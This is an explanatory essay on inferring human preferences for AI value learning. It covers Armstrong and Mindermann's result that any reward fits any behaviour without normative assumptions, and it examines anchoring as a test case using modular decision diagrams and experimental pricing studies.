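# Inferring human values from the internal structure of decision-making: modules, errors and normative assumptions

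## Why behaviour alone does not show what a person wants

Economists infer what people want from what they buy, and engineers who build artificial intelligence (AI) try to infer it from what people say, click and demonstrate. Neither can observe preferences directly, and the decision process that turns preferences into acts is subject to lapses, miscalculations and temptations. The same act can therefore come from one preference carried out well or a different one carried out badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A year later, Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to reduce it by looking inside the decision process, dividing it into parts, and classing some of the influences on a choice as error.

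Suppose Ruth tells her friends that she is on a diet, eats cake when somebody offers it at a birthday party, and walks past the cakes in the supermarket the next day without buying any. Perhaps she wants to lose weight but cannot resist cake within arm's reach. Or perhaps she wants cake at parties but not at home, and talks about a diet because her friends do. She may also want nothing in particular and act from habit. Asking her does not settle the question, because her answer is also behaviour, and somebody still has to decide whether she is reporting a wish, being polite or fooling herself.

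### Policies, rewards and planners

Four terms make the problem precise. A *policy*, π, maps every situation to the action an agent would take in it, including situations that never come up. A *reward function*, R, represents what the agent wants by giving a numerical value R(s, a) to each action a in each situation s. Armstrong and Mindermann use values from −1 to 1. A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's rationality and irrationality, from careful foresight to forgetfulness. A *planner-reward pair* (p, R) is a planner and a reward function that together produce the policy, so that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a pair "compatible" with the policy.

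The task is then to infer p and R from π. This is like trying to identify two numbers knowing only that their product is twelve.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer that knows Ruth's whole policy and how the world responds to her actions. This observer can already predict everything she will do, so watching her for longer would not resolve any remaining doubt about what she wants.

### The usual assumption: people are rational, with some noise

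Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning version of this task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and an algorithm finds, by trial and error, a policy that earns high reward. The inverse problem is to find a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the field to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell. The largest published application they know of is a model of route choice for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters, trained on 110 million trips. Those trips showed how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery against each other, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

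Anyone who uses such a method has to settle on a planner before the data can reveal a reward. The common choice is *noisy rationality*, or Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, including its later consequences, and the sum runs over all the available actions b. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. A person with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β almost always chooses the best action. Suppose that declining the cake is worth 1 to Ruth and eating it is worth 0. With β = 1 she eats it about 27 per cent of the time, and with β = 3 about 5 per cent.

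The assumption is still in common use. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes language models on people's comparisons between outputs. The paper adds that standard approaches hold β fixed. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same formula to demonstrations. When β is very large, each demonstration is treated as conclusive evidence that the person preferred what she did to every alternative.

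The inference fails when a mistake is frequent. Suppose Ruth makes the mistake of eating the cake at eight parties out of ten. Dividing the two probabilities and taking the logarithm gives β × (Q(eat) − Q(decline)) = log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. This is positive, so eating has the higher value for any positive β. A noisily rational person choosing between two options errs less than half the time, so a lapse that happens at most parties has to count as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues on this failure, which occurs because people depart from rationality in systematic ways and their repeated suboptimal actions distort the inference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that an agent could follow the Boltzmann formula perfectly only if it estimated the value of every action perfectly, which is an odd requirement for what seems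 to be a model of limited minds.

Even when a person is noisily rational, her behaviour does not fully determine her reward. Adding the same amount to every reward, or doubling them all, does not change which action is best. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as harmless, since the order of preference stays the same. Less obviously, rewards can cancel over time. If she receives a bonus on entering a room and loses the same amount on leaving (adjusted for any discount on the future), her choices do not change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem that, however rich the data, the behaviour of an expert who follows the noisy-rational rule determines the reward only up to a "potential", an arbitrary number attached to each state.

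Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that a person takes it. This reward reproduces her behaviour perfectly, whatever she really wants, because it is calculated from that behaviour.

The right additional data can reduce this kind of ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. But the proof assumes that the observer knows the planner. An observer who does not know how rational the person is faces a further ambiguity, which is the subject of Armstrong and Mindermann's results.

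### Any reward fits any behaviour

They prove in Theorem 1 that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. They also prove that for every planner p that can produce π, there is a reward function R with p(R) = π.

Given π and R, the first half of the proof defines p as the planner that outputs π for every reward function, so p(R) = π. The other half is true by definition, because saying that p can produce π means that some reward function makes p output π. The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but its consequence is large. For any reward function we assign to Ruth, even one on which she wants to be as ill as possible, some planner makes it fit everything she will ever do.

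To calculate how likely Ruth's behaviour is given a certain reward, an observer has to average over the planners she might have. The observer cannot calculate that average without first assigning a probability to each planner, and cannot infer those probabilities from her behaviour, because every pair of planner and reward that remains possible predicts the same behaviour.

Most of the planners that Theorem 1 allows look contrived and might be ruled out for that reason. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore single out three *degenerate pairs* of a planner and a reward function, all of which fit the policy perfectly. One pair puts all of the information about the policy into the planner, another puts it all into the reward function, and the third reverses the sign of both parts of the second.

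The indifferent pair is (p_π, 0). The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs π whatever the reward. Under this pair, Ruth wants nothing.

In the greedy pair, (p_g, R_π), the planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function R_π gives 1 to the action the policy takes and 0 to every other action. Under this pair, Ruth is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does.

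Negating both the planner and the reward function of the greedy pair gives the reversed greedy pair, (−p_g, −R_π). Its planner picks the action with the lowest reward, and its reward function gives −1 to whatever Ruth does. Under this interpretation, Ruth hates everything she does, and does it because she is perfectly anti-rational.

The same trick works on any pair, including a sensible one. The negative of a planner p, defined by −p(R) = p(−R), reverses the sign of the reward function and then plans as p does. If (p, R) fits Ruth's behaviour, so does (−p, −R), because the two reversals cancel. The table lists all of these pairs for Ruth's two choices, starting with the account most people would endorse if they believed her about the diet.

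| Pair | What she wants | How she turns wants into actions | Was the party cake a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed pair | +½ for declining cake at the party or leaving it in the shop, −½ for eating or buying it | Picks the higher reward, except that she takes cake within arm's reach | Yes |
| Endorsed pair with both signs flipped | +½ for eating or buying cake, −½ for declining or leaving it | Picks the lower reward, except that she takes cake within arm's reach | No; leaving the shop without cake was |
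| Indifferent pair | 0 for everything | Eats at the party and leaves cake in the shop, whatever the rewards | No; nothing could be |
| Greedy pair | 1 for eating at the party, 1 for leaving cake in the shop, 0 otherwise | Picks the highest reward | No |
| Reversed greedy pair | −1 for eating at the party, −1 for leaving cake in the shop, 0 otherwise | Picks the lowest reward | Yes, and so was everything else |

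All five rows predict the same two actions, but they differ on what Ruth wants and where she went wrong. Observations of her give no evidence about either without some assumption about her planner.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists constantly face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. One would expect that preference to favour the endorsed pair over one in which Ruth hates everything she does. Armstrong recalls in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that he first thought simplicity might help.

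The measure of simplicity here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. A string of a million nines is simple by this measure, because a one-line loop prints it. The results of a million coin tosses are almost certainly complex, since no program much shorter than the list will reproduce them.

Now take any pair that fits Ruth's behaviour, as complicated as you like, and suppose that you have a program for it. A few short additions turn that program into a program for each of the degenerate pairs:

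1. Apply the planner to the reward function. The output is the policy π.
2. For the indifferent pair, write a planner that ignores its input and returns π, and attach a reward of zero.
3. For the greedy pair, write a reward function that checks whether an action is the one π takes and returns 1 or 0, and attach the planner that picks the highest reward.
4. For the reversed greedy pair, build the greedy pair and put a minus sign on each half.

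Flipping the endorsed pair takes even less code, only the two minus signs. None of these additions depends on how complicated Ruth is. In most programming languages, the greedy planner needs only a loop over the actions, a comparison and a stored best value.

Let K(p, R) be the complexity of a pair, and let c be the most that any of these conversions adds to it. Then K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c for every compatible pair (p, R), and the same bound holds for the two greedy pairs. Since (p, R) can be the simplest compatible pair, all three degenerate pairs have complexity within c of the minimum. Flipping any pair also changes its complexity by at most c.

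The result depends on the programming language, because program length does. One could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the endorsed pair while every other pair needs an enormously long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language "c-reasonable" if the conversions add at most c, and they prove their propositions only for such languages, with c small. How to define a reasonable language in general is an old open problem. For any two languages, the difference in complexity stays below some constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Still, a language in which "do the opposite" or "ignore the input" takes a very long program would be a strange choice, and anyone who chose it to exclude the degenerate pairs would be adding a hidden assumption about Ruth.

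The proofs do not show that simplicity favours other pairs over the endorsed one. That would require the endorsed pair to be clearly more complex than the minimum, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture and argue for but do not prove. They acknowledge that their arguments are mostly qualitative, since a formal definition of a "reasonable" pair would probably solve the whole problem.

They first point to how detailed human bias is. An endorsed pair would have to specify how far each bias moves each choice, whereas a degenerate pair gives the same answer everywhere (Ruth never errs, or she always does). They then point out that people judge rationality differently. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, subjects disagreed about which choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing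 an argument. If people who know the same facts about Ruth would decompose her policy differently, then choosing one decomposition seems to require information that her policy does not contain. Finally, they note that people have looked for a simple rule for thousands of years without finding one.

The long search is weak evidence, which Armstrong and Mindermann call indicative, not proof. The detail in human bias makes the endorsed pair complex, but Ruth's policy is complex too, and only the comparison between them matters. If Ruth's brain contains something like a store of wants, and some machinery that acts on them imperfectly, the shortest program for her policy might run through those parts, and the endorsed pair would be about as simple as any. The disagreement between people is harder to answer, but it is not proof either. If the endorsed pair were the shortest, the instruction "take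 the shortest" would pick it out, whatever people thought about it.

Even in that lucky case, the programs for the degenerate pairs and the flipped pair would be longer by at most c. Whether so small a gap matters depends on how strongly one prefers simplicity. Under the usual rule, each extra binary digit in a program halves its prior probability, so a pair whose program is ten digits shorter is favoured by about a thousand to one. But which pair has that advantage may depend on details of the programming language, which are a poor basis for deciding whether Ruth wants to be well or ill.

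Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length penalises the greedy pair, which has to run the whole policy once for every available action. The indifferent pair avoids this penalty because it runs about as fast as the policy itself, and the greedy pairs avoid it if the planner can read the reward function's source code. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs but allows mixtures of them, such as a Ruth who is indifferent at parties and greedy in shops. Rohin Shah, who republished Armstrong's post in a series on value learning, however, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He considers it only suggestive about regularisation, the techniques that machine-learning engineers use to favour simple models.

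A reader of the post thought that a few obvious facts could rule out wrong reward functions where simplicity cannot. That morning he had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, and he thought this was enough to reject any reward function on which he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that rejecting any particular reward function is easy, but that a great many bad ones remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and that adding enough examples to exclude them all amounts to writing the right one by hand. The reader still held that natural assumptions are plentiful. They agree that some assumption is needed, since the sandwich is evidence against a reward function on which the man wanted to be stabbed only if we already assume that he did what he wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, meaning an assumption about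 what an agent values, or what counts as its mistake, that observation alone cannot establish.

### The cost of guessing wrong

A wrong reward function might do little harm if a cautious plan served Ruth reasonably well whatever she wanted. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann use *regret*, which is the reward the best possible plan would get minus the reward the chosen plan gets, both measured by the true reward function.

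Suppose a machine orders the food for ten of Ruth's parties without knowing whether she wants cake. If she does, each party with cake is worth +1 to her and each party without it −1. Ordering ten cakes then scores 10 and ordering none scores −10, so ordering none has a regret of 20, the largest possible. If her wishes are the reverse, ordering ten cakes has a regret of 20. Ordering five cakes scores 0 in both cases, which gives a regret of 10, and no plan can guarantee a lower one.

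Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved the general bound for robots with faulty reward sensors, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to irrational people. If R is the reward function with the widest gap between the most a plan can earn, M, and the least, m, and the machine's plan earns v, then its regret under R is M − v. Under −R the same plan earns −v and the best plan earns −m, so its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so the larger is at least half of that. Since nothing in Ruth's behaviour distinguishes R from −R, every plan risks at least half of the greatest regret that any plan could incur.

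The bound concerns the worst case among all conceivable reward functions and does not indicate how likely that case is. It would no longer hold once somebody had grounds to exclude −R. Everitt and colleagues do not find their own theorem surprising, because they had allowed every possible fault in the sensor. Their example is a house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. That reading may be false, but if the robot leaves to bake cakes, the reading for cakes may be the false one instead. To make progress, they assume that the readings in certain states are reliable and that only a limited number of the others are not. For Ruth, the counterpart would be a set of choices that somebody vouches are free of error.

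### What an agent does, is and wants

In *An algorithm with preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes what an agent *does* (its output in the world), what it *is* (the algorithm it runs) and what it *wants*. Its wants are a reward function that somebody constructs by interpreting what it does, and possibly what it is. Researchers easily overlook this interpretation because they tend to begin with a sentence such as "the agent maximises u with limited rationality", which describes an algorithm that already has a variable for wants. A person's algorithm has no variable marked this way. The interpreter has to rewrite it as an algorithm that has one and give that variable a value, and there are many ways to do so.

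The original version of Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a very simple agent. Its entire program is to press button 0, switch to button 1 if an outsider presses button X, and switch back if X is pressed again. The agent may want to press button 0, with X acting as a kind of coercive brain surgery. It may want to press button 1, with X releasing it from annoying social obligations. Or it may want to press whichever button it is currently pressing, with X changing its tastes. Knowing both the agent's behaviour and its program does not settle which of these it wants.

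But this agent has almost no internal structure, whereas a person has a great deal. The planner-reward results deliberately ignore that structure and treat a planner only as a map from rewards to policies. This follows the principle of *algorithmic equivalence*, which counts two algorithms as the same if they have the same inputs and outputs. On that principle, a Ruth who struggles against temptation and a Ruth who calmly wants party cake are the same, provided they would act alike in every situation. In the original post, Armstrong set the wiring of the brain aside "just for the moment" and said that, with extra assumptions, it might teach an observer more. In *Beyond algorithmic equivalence: algorithmic noise* (2018), he drops the principle and looks at the wiring, in the form of computer code, a box diagram or a brain scan, though he notes that the theorem also has a counterpart for algorithms.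 An appendix to the paper with Mindermann illustrates what looking inside might add, using two short poker programs that make the same move for opposite reasons.

A commenter on the 2018 post doubted that internal structure adds any information, since two different mechanisms will normally produce different behaviour if the inputs are varied enough. Armstrong conceded that the two kinds of evidence might be equivalent for a superintelligent AI that could examine every counterfactual case, but said his aim was the practical one of getting more information from behaviour, brain structure and scans together than from behaviour alone. Examining Ruth's decision process could reduce the need for observation by showing what she would do in situations where nobody has watched her. By Theorem 1, however, even her complete policy does not determine what she wants, so her internal structure must also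 provide information that no list of her actions contains, such as the process by which seeing the cake affected her choice.

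## A worked example: is anchoring an error or a preference?

Armstrong applied the idea of looking inside the decision-making process to anchoring, which is people's tendency to shift their numerical answers towards a number they have just considered, even an irrelevant one. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. Subjects who had seen a high number gave higher estimates, even though they had watched the wheel produce it.

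We can check an estimate like that against a fact, but there is no correct answer to how much Ruth should be willing to pay for a keyboard. If she offers more after writing down a high number, perhaps the number distorted her answer, or perhaps she enjoys naming prices close to numbers she has recently heard. Nearly everybody would pick the first explanation, which makes anchoring a convenient test. A method that infers values from internal structure should produce the same conclusion and a reason for it.

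### One price, four wirings

The person in *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* sees an object X and a random whole number n from 0 to 99, and then states a price:

H(n, X) = ¾ V(X) + ¼ n

V(X) is a valuation of the object and does not depend on n. It is the average of three numbers, each returned by a different module. Need tracks how much the person needs the object, Emo tracks how she feels when she sees it, and Sim compares it with similar objects.

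The formula doesn't specify where n enters. Armstrong draws four diagrams of the information flow. In two, n feeds into Sim or Need, and he classes its effect as error because a random number has no bearing on how much Ruth needs a keyboard or on what similar keyboards are worth. In another, n feeds into Emo. Feelings do respond to things unconnected with the object, and if n were a scream instead of a number, we would expect it to affect her. Someone arguing that people enjoy naming prices near a number they have just heard would want n to enter there, so Armstrong counts this arrangement as weak evidence that anchoring is not a bias. The evidence is weak partly because Emo covers only short-term feelings, as he told a reader who had suggested treating it as the person's true utility function.

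He regards the remaining diagram as uninformative. That would be fair for any diagram in which n enters only at the last step, where the price is put together, because that step has no other function that would help us judge whether n is relevant.

Armstrong gives no figures, so these are invented. Ruth writes down 90 and looks at a keyboard. Need returns $40, Emo $20 and Sim $30, so her valuation is their average, $30, and her price is ¾ × 30 + ¼ × 90 = $45. The price is the same if n instead enters one module, that module returns three quarters of the sum of its own value and n, and the other two return three quarters of their own values.

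| Where n enters | Need returns | Emo returns | Sim returns | Price (the average) | Armstrong's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 97.50 | 15 | 22.50 | 45 | Error |
| Sim | 30 | 15 | 90 | 45 | Error |
| Emo | 30 | 82.50 | 22.50 | 45 | Weak evidence of a preference |

The rows match for every object and number, because adding n to one term of an average has the same effect as adding it to another. An observer who saw only numbers, objects and prices could not tell the rows apart.

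The commenter who doubted that internal structure adds any information had asked for a concrete example of an internal difference that does not show on the outside. The table is one, as long as n and X are the only inputs. Even a keyboard Ruth felt nothing for would not reveal the difference, since Emo's own value would be zero but n would still pass through it. However, the commenter is right if something can act on a single module, because the difference can then show in her behaviour. A drug that made Emo return zero for any input would lower her price to $17.50 if n entered through Emo, but only to $40 if n entered through Need or Sim.

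Armstrong agreed that the wirings are detectable in a model this clean, but said that a few almost irrelevant cross-connections would make detecting them much harder. Arguably, the drug test already uses structural knowledge, since nobody would think of switching Emo off without some idea that it was there.

His reading also depends heavily on the modules' names. Swapping the labels Emo and Sim would turn an error into a preference. He therefore wants to label each module by what it does on other occasions (Sim, for instance, always retrieves memories of similar objects).

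### What is left after removing the error

Suppose n enters through Sim and everyone agrees to call its influence an error. Armstrong proposes to "trim" such errors, meaning to assign them to the planner and leave them out of the reward function. How much is the keyboard then worth to Ruth?

One could drop n and restore the valuation to its full weight, which gives $30. One could also keep the formula and set n to zero, which gives ¾ × 30 = $22.50, or set n to the average of the numbers she might have drawn, about 50, which gives $35.

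Each of these answers can be paired with a planner that produces the observed price of $45. If the keyboard is worth $30 to her, the planner reduces that by a quarter and adds n/4. If it is worth $22.50, the planner just adds n/4. If it is worth $35, the planner adds (n − 50)/4, so people who draw an average number make no error. This is a small example of the ambiguity of planner-reward pairs, and it persists even though everybody agrees on which arrow is the mistake.

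Nothing in the wired version computes the average of the three original values, although the formula contains V(X) and so seems to support $30. Deleting the arrow from n to Sim makes the modules return 30, 15 and 22.50, which average $22.50. Getting $30 requires treating the 25% markdown as part of the same error, and the diagram gives no evidence either way.

The choice matters to anyone acting on Ruth's behalf. If the shop charges $25, an assistant should buy the keyboard if the baseline is $30 or $35, but not if it is $22.50. All three methods rank objects in the same order, since each result rises with V(X), but they give different dollar values for the same object.

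Trimming also requires the weight that Ruth herself puts on the number. If that weight is w, restoring the valuation to full weight gives V = (H − wn) / (1 − w). With a price of $45 and a number of 90, the keyboard is worth $40 to her if w is 0.1, $30 if it is 0.25, and $15 if it is 0.4. Individual weights are hard to measure. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, by Röseler, Weber and colleagues, bases its conclusion on more than 50,000 anchored estimates. An average weight for a population may be usable, but a correction for one person is much less reliable.

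### Do irrelevant numbers really change prices?

Armstrong took his objects from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). In that study, 55 business students in a market research course at MIT saw six products: a cordless trackball, a cordless keyboard, two wines, a design book and Belgian chocolates. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay.

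The purchases were real. A random device determined whether the yes-or-no answer or the stated maximum would count. If the maximum counted, the student bought the product at a randomly drawn price, provided that this price did not exceed the maximum. Overstating the maximum risked paying more than the product was worth to the student, and understating it risked missing a bargain, so students did best by stating their true maximum.

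Students with digits above the median offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than those below it. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the lowest digits offered $16 on average and the fifth with the highest offered $56. For the chocolates, the averages were about $10 and $21. The correlation between digits and price ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 across the products. If the digits were spread evenly, those of the top and bottom fifths differ by about 80 on average, so the weight on n is about 0.5 for the keyboard and 0.14 for the chocolates, and Armstrong's weight of a quarter is a reasonable middle value.

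More than 95 per cent of the same students priced the keyboard above the trackball and the highly rated wine above the other one. So their answers contained stable information about which things they preferred, but much less about what those things were worth in money. The baselines for trimming also differ on monetary worth.

One could try to avoid anchoring by asking people for a price without giving them a number first. Ariely and colleagues tried this in another experiment, in which 132 people who had already heard an unpleasant high-pitched tone named the smallest payment they would accept for listening to it again. Those first asked about a payment of 50 cents wanted 60 cents on average, those first asked about 10 cents wanted 40, and those given no starting number wanted 44. Even the 44 cents may not be a true value free of distortion, because everyone in the experiment had studied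 a chart of possible prices from 5 cents to a dollar, which may have served as an anchor too. Ariely and colleagues doubt that there was any definite price to distort. They suggest that people arrive with a range of acceptable prices, and that whatever influences their first decision then determines the later ones.

Attempts to replicate the result with prices have had mixed results. In 2012 Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found no effect for any of six products. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) ran three experiments with 392 students to find out why. They compared social security digits with numbers drawn from a deck of cards marked 0 to 99, students in class with students recruited by email, and an exercise presented as teaching with one presented as research. None of these variations detectably changed the effect, which also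 persisted when each product had its own number and when students first recalled what they had paid for similar things.

Yoon and colleagues pooled 30 product results from five studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the number and the price. In a separate analysis of the pooled data, each extra unit in the number added 0.23 units of currency to the price, which is close to Armstrong's invented weight. They saw no sign that selective publication explained the results. But the effect was larger when the numbers spanned the range of prices people might plausibly pay. For the chocolates in their first experiment, $25 was more than about nine students in ten would pay, so raising the number from 25 to 75 could hardly matter. Armstrong's formula, however, gives n the same weight at any size.

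A year later, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, found no significant anchoring effect. Each of their 316 subjects rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then named the lowest price they would accept. Each extra euro in the rolled price raised the lowest acceptable price by about two cents, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −10 to +14 cents. A weight of a quarter would have raised it by 25 cents, which is well outside that interval.

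Ioannidis and colleagues then compared experiments in which people made real transactions. Anchoring appeared when the number was informative or subjects might have thought it was, and disappeared when subjects knew it was uninformative. The researchers counted social security digits as numbers that subjects might have thought informative, because about a third of the subjects in one earlier experiment had believed the digits meant something. They classified the numbered cards used by Yoon and colleagues the same way, because the instructions did not rule out a link between a card and the real price.

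The broader literature mostly supports them on this. The latest large meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effect sizes from judgements of every kind, not only prices. Answers were 0.825 standard deviations higher after high anchors than after low ones, and the effect stayed large after a correction for publication bias. But it was smaller or absent when the anchors were random numbers. The preregistered *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, with 1,968 participants, also found smaller effects for numbers that carried less information about the answer. Financial incentives reduced the effect in the meta-analysis but made little difference in the metastudy.

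Still, few pricing experiments have used numbers that subjects knew to be random, and nearly all of those come from two research groups. It seems safe to say that numbers people might take for a hint do move prices, but it is doubtful whether numbers they know to be meaningless move prices by more than a trivial amount.

### An arrow into Sim can carry information

This matters for Armstrong's argument because his reason for calling n an error in Sim is that n is random. Suppose Ruth half believes that the number on her card hints at the shop price. Sim then treats the number as it would any price she hears, and her mistake is a false belief about the card. Telling her how the card was chosen would correct that belief, and her price might then need no adjustment.

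If the number were the price of a similar keyboard, it would be reasonable for Ruth to let it influence her. Brzozowicz (2020), in *The Robustness of the Anchoring Effect in Valuation Tasks*, ran four laboratory experiments on a cosmetic product and found that only one kind of anchor, the real price of a similar product, affected what people would pay. A diagram could show the influence of such a price and the influence of Ruth's card as the same arrow. To call one of them an error, an observer needs facts from outside her head about where the number came from and whether it has anything to do with keyboards.

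Armstrong's later model, in *Anchoring vs taste: a model*, distinguishes anchoring from taste in a different way. An agent prices a bar of chocolate at £1 or £3, depending on an anchor in one scenario and on whether the bar contains nuts in the other. One component of the agent models the question and another assesses the bar's value. When the bar contains nuts, the first component passes that fact to the second as part of the question. The anchor reaches the second component by another route, without being part of the question. Even with this difference, Armstrong needs a normative assumption to call anchoring a bias and the liking for nuts a preference.

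### Does the number change how people feel?

The case for treating anchoring as a preference depends on the wiring through Emo, and Ariely and colleagues have some evidence on that. They asked 90 MIT students to turn the first three digits of their social security numbers into a sum of money, so that 678 became $6.78, and to say whether they would accept that sum to listen to the unpleasant tone for five minutes. Students with low digits later asked for $3.55 on average, and those with high digits for $5.76. The students then ranked the tone among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds, having a blood test and running out of toothpaste at night. If high digits had made the tone feel worse, those students should have ranked it as more annoying, but they did not.

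Another experiment used durations instead of prices. Fifty-nine people chose between listening to the tone and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Those who had first considered one minute of the tone would listen for 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, and those who had considered three minutes would listen for 162. So a high number of minutes made people more willing to hear the tone, whereas a high number of dollars had made them less willing. If the numbers changed how people felt about the tone, a high number would have to make it seem less unpleasant in one experiment and more unpleasant in the other. A simpler explanation is that people's answers move towards whatever number they have just considered.

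None of this rules out the preference Armstrong actually described, a pleasure in naming numbers close to those one has recently heard. Someone with that preference need not feel differently about the tone. But she should enjoy echoing a number from a die as much as one from a social security card, and the wine sellers in Amsterdam showed no sign of this. A defender could reply that people enjoy echoing only numbers that look informative. By Theorem 1, some reward function of this sort will always fit, but this one has been adjusted to match the behavior that a mistake would produce.

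### The number may enter somewhere else

Psychologists' theories of anchoring differ on where the number enters the decision process. According to the theory of selective accessibility, considering a number as a possible answer brings to mind facts that agree with it. Yoon and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mussweiler and Strack asked people about the average price of a German car. After a high anchor, people recognised words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW" faster than "Golf" and "VW", and after a low anchor the pattern reversed. In Armstrong's model, the number would be entering Sim.

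In Tversky and Kahneman's original theory, people start at the number and adjust until they reach an answer that seems acceptable. The number is where the search for a price begins, not an input to any of the three modules, so Need, Emo and Sim could all work perfectly and the answer could still be too high. The results of *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* fit this theory better than they fit selective accessibility. They also fit accounts in which anchors have more effect when judgement is less precise. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* supports that idea with 11 preregistered experiments on 3,552 adults, in which anchors had more effect for larger quantities, which people perceive less precisely.

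If adjustment is the right theory, Armstrong's argument from the function of a module doesn't apply, because there is no such module. One could still call the number's influence a mistake, for instance because Ruth would not want a card to set her price, but that reason can't come from the diagram.

Memory may also hide an anchor's influence. Ariely and colleagues had 44 students price three sounds after questions about 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising order for some and falling order for others. By the third sound, everyone had seen the same three numbers. Those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and those who had started with 90 asked for 63, although the question they had just answered should have pulled them the other way. It seems that the first number shaped the students' first price, which they remembered and tried to stay consistent with. An observer who traced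 the causes of the third price might therefore find no direct input from an irrelevant number, only one from the student's memory of what she had asked for similar sounds, which is the kind of input Sim is supposed to have.

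## Dividing a decision process into modules

In Armstrong's diagrams of anchoring, Need, Emo and Sim are already separate modules, and the only question is which of them the number enters. A real decision process, whether in a brain or a trained neural network, has many small, connected parts, and researchers have to work out where one module ends and the next begins. Several methods try to do this without interpreting the modules.

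### Three levels of access

In a later post, *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge is knowledge of the agent's policy. *White-box* knowledge adds the algorithm that produces the policy, including its parts and how they connect. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds a label for each part, such as "beliefs", "preferences" or "action selector".

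A reader compared the white-box level to stepping through a program in a debugger with every name in the code replaced by a random string. You could still see that module A calls module B, but you would not know that A holds the program's beliefs. Armstrong agreed with the comparison.

Full access at one level gives, at least in principle, full knowledge at that level. Someone who can run the agent in any environment can compute its whole policy. The difficulty is in moving up a level or starting with only partial access. People deal with each other through a mixture of black-box access and ready-made tags. They watch what others do, and they already believe, for instance, that a person who freezes on a stage is probably afraid. When Ruth's friends attribute the party cake to temptation, they apply a tagged model of her mind without having seen the mechanism.

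### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

As the anchoring diagrams showed, different mechanisms can produce the same policy. One reason is that a mechanism can contain idle components. If we added a module to Ruth's pricing process that worked out her favourite colour and then discarded the result, she would name the same prices. Armstrong's example is a physics in which angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. Equivalent formulations, such as the matrix and wave versions of quantum mechanics, can also look very different and make the same predictions.

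Engineers face this problem in system identification, where they build models of a system from its recorded inputs and outputs. They usually choose a model that suits their purpose. For example, a straight-line fit is good enough for many rough jobs but useless for calibrating a sensitive particle detector. Alternatively, they take a grey-box approach, in which they settle on a class of models in advance and use the data to choose a model from it. Others prefer the model with the shortest program.

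Choosing a model by its purpose is awkward in Ruth's case. A shop that only needs to predict her offer for a keyboard can use Armstrong's one-line formula, which has no modules. An assistant checking whether she is overpaying needs a model that keeps the random number separate from her valuation, but we were trying to find out whether that separation matters to her values.

Armstrong thinks that simplicity works very well for inferring mechanism from behaviour, even though it fails to identify a reward function. It would remove the favourite-colour module, which lengthens the program and changes nothing. But he doubts that the simplest division into modules is the one that separates preferences from everything else. A reader disagreed, arguing that modular programs are short because they reuse code. The reader pointed out that hockey teams switch ends for the second period, and that what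 happens next is much easier to describe if one has already separated what each team is trying to do from how it plays. Armstrong replied that this division comes easily to people because they already have a theory of other minds, and that it may not be simple for an agent without one. He also said the question was worth investigating empirically.

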